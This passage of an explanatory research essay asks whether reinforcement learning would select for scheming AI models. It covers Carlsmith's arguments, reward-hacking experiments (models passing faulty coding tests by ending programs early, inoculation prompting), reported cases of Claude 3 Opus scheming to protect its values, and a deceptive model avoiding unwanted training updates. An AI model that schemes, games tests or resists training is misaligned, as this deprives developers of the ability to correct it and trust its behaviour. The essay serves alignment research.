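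The long-term goal may also appear occasionally before training reinforces it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* cites Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model that rarely schemed overall, but did so to protect animal welfare in some contexts and its long-run harmlessness in others. Based on the locked-chest count, tens of thousands of attempts might be enough to reinforce scheming if it appeared in one attempt in a thousand and clearly raised the reward.

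But *SimHack* (2026) finds that a model's initial rate of reward hacking doesn't determine when hacking takes off, because the order of the tasks, the number of attempts and the learning rate all matter. A model that rarely hacks at first can discover an exploit and quickly come to use it regularly.

If the original model already earns 1.00, a schemer can't do better, and its extra reasoning might slightly lower its reward, so training doesn't push the model toward scheming. Carlsmith's second story therefore assumes that the model still earns less than full reward when it comes to understand its situation. Under GRPO, a model that always earns full reward stops changing. Jose and Stastny (2026) saw this in *Shallow Beliefs*, where a model's misalignment stayed flat once it had learned to hack nearly every time.

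### A new motive for the same behaviour

In the games and puzzles, the better policy behaved visibly differently from the worse one. An agent in Pitfall! had to leave the starting area to find treasure, and an agent with a locked chest had to pick up the hammer. A schemer in training may behave the same way as a well-meaning model, but for a different reason. If so, both get the same reward, and the reward landscape between them is flat.

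*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes three kinds of model that could earn the maximum reward. One wants reward or something close to it, another schemes, and the third has a collection of narrower habits that happen to produce the right behaviour. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that reward hacking is compatible with all three, so observing it doesn't reveal the motive. The kind that training produces may then depend on what the model was like before training and on which motives are simplest or quickest to act on.

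Jose and Stastny's main experiment shows that models can learn the same rewarded behaviour yet differ widely in other ways. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by hacking, such as by ending the program before the tests ran. The prompt described the hacks. In some runs it also stated that hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case, a method called inoculation prompting. Models learned to hack with or without that statement. Without it they became broadly misaligned, but with it they scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to hack.

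Jose and Stastny then tried to convey the same message earlier in training, using about 56,000 synthetic documents. The resulting models described reward hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning, and learned to hack sooner. But they ended up more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Developers therefore can't rely on a model's statements about a behaviour to predict how training on that behaviour will change the model.

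The experiments show that the same reward can lead to different models, but they don't measure motives directly. They compare how models behave on other tests, and a model could do badly on those without having a long-term plan.

Language models can, to some extent, try out motives as they do actions, because they often write out their reasoning before they answer, and GRPO treats that reasoning as part of the attempt. If a model sometimes writes that it should do well in order to keep its influence, and those attempts succeed more often than others, training will make that reasoning more common. If they succeed equally often, training has no consistent effect on it.

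A scheming motive might also become more common during training if it tended to appear in successful attempts, though nobody has shown this. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a possible parallel from training with rewards that contained different biases. Models began to exploit some biases as early as step 68 and others only at step 478. The biases exploited early were more closely linked to doing the task well, so models needed less exploration to discover them.

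### How much weight the record can bear

The evidence about low-reward regions has little bearing on Carlsmith's first story, because in that story training doesn't have to search for a schemer. The model's long-term goal comes from how it generalises, and it starts to scheme when it understands its situation. Anders and Alex, in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, suggest that a model may lean towards rewards beyond the episode before reinforcement learning begins. One reason is that the text it learned from often refers to an AI by a single name, as if all its copies were one individual. This tendency could survive if training puts little or no pressure on it.

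The record offers some support for removing long-term goals early, because when a model openly gives up reward now for more later, training can select against the goal. But the ways in which agents get stuck could also protect a schemer. If a model already earned full reward by scheming, ordinary training would not push it to change, and a deceptive model might avoid trying anything that would lead to an update it didn't want. A barrier between schemers and other models would make it harder to train a schemer into an honest model, as well as an honest model into a schemer.

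For the second story, the record is a good reason not to assume that training finds whatever earns the most reward. The standard agents on Pitfall! trained for billions of frames and still earned nothing, even though a much better policy existed. Six of the eight models in *Countdown-Code* didn't learn an easy way to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. In the predator-prey experiment, agents stopped learning to hunt when the researchers raised the penalty for a failed attempt. If a half-formed schemer does earn less, training could fail to produce a fully formed one for the same reason, and experiments as well as intuition would support Carlsmith's objection.

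But the analogy is weak in important ways. The game agents mostly started with no knowledge of their task, whereas a language model starts out knowing a lot about AI training and may already reason about it. Developers also train it on tasks of varying difficulty, and the easier tasks can help a policy get past a region that it would not cross if trained only on the hardest task. Most importantly, the game agents' failures came from differences in behaviour that changed the reward, whereas a change in a model's motives might not affect the reward at all.

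The record therefore counts against the second story only if there is a dip in reward, which nobody has yet looked for. Researchers could look for one by building models with long-term goals of different strengths, varying how readily the models reason about training, and comparing their rewards on the same tasks. Even a clear dip would not refute the first story.
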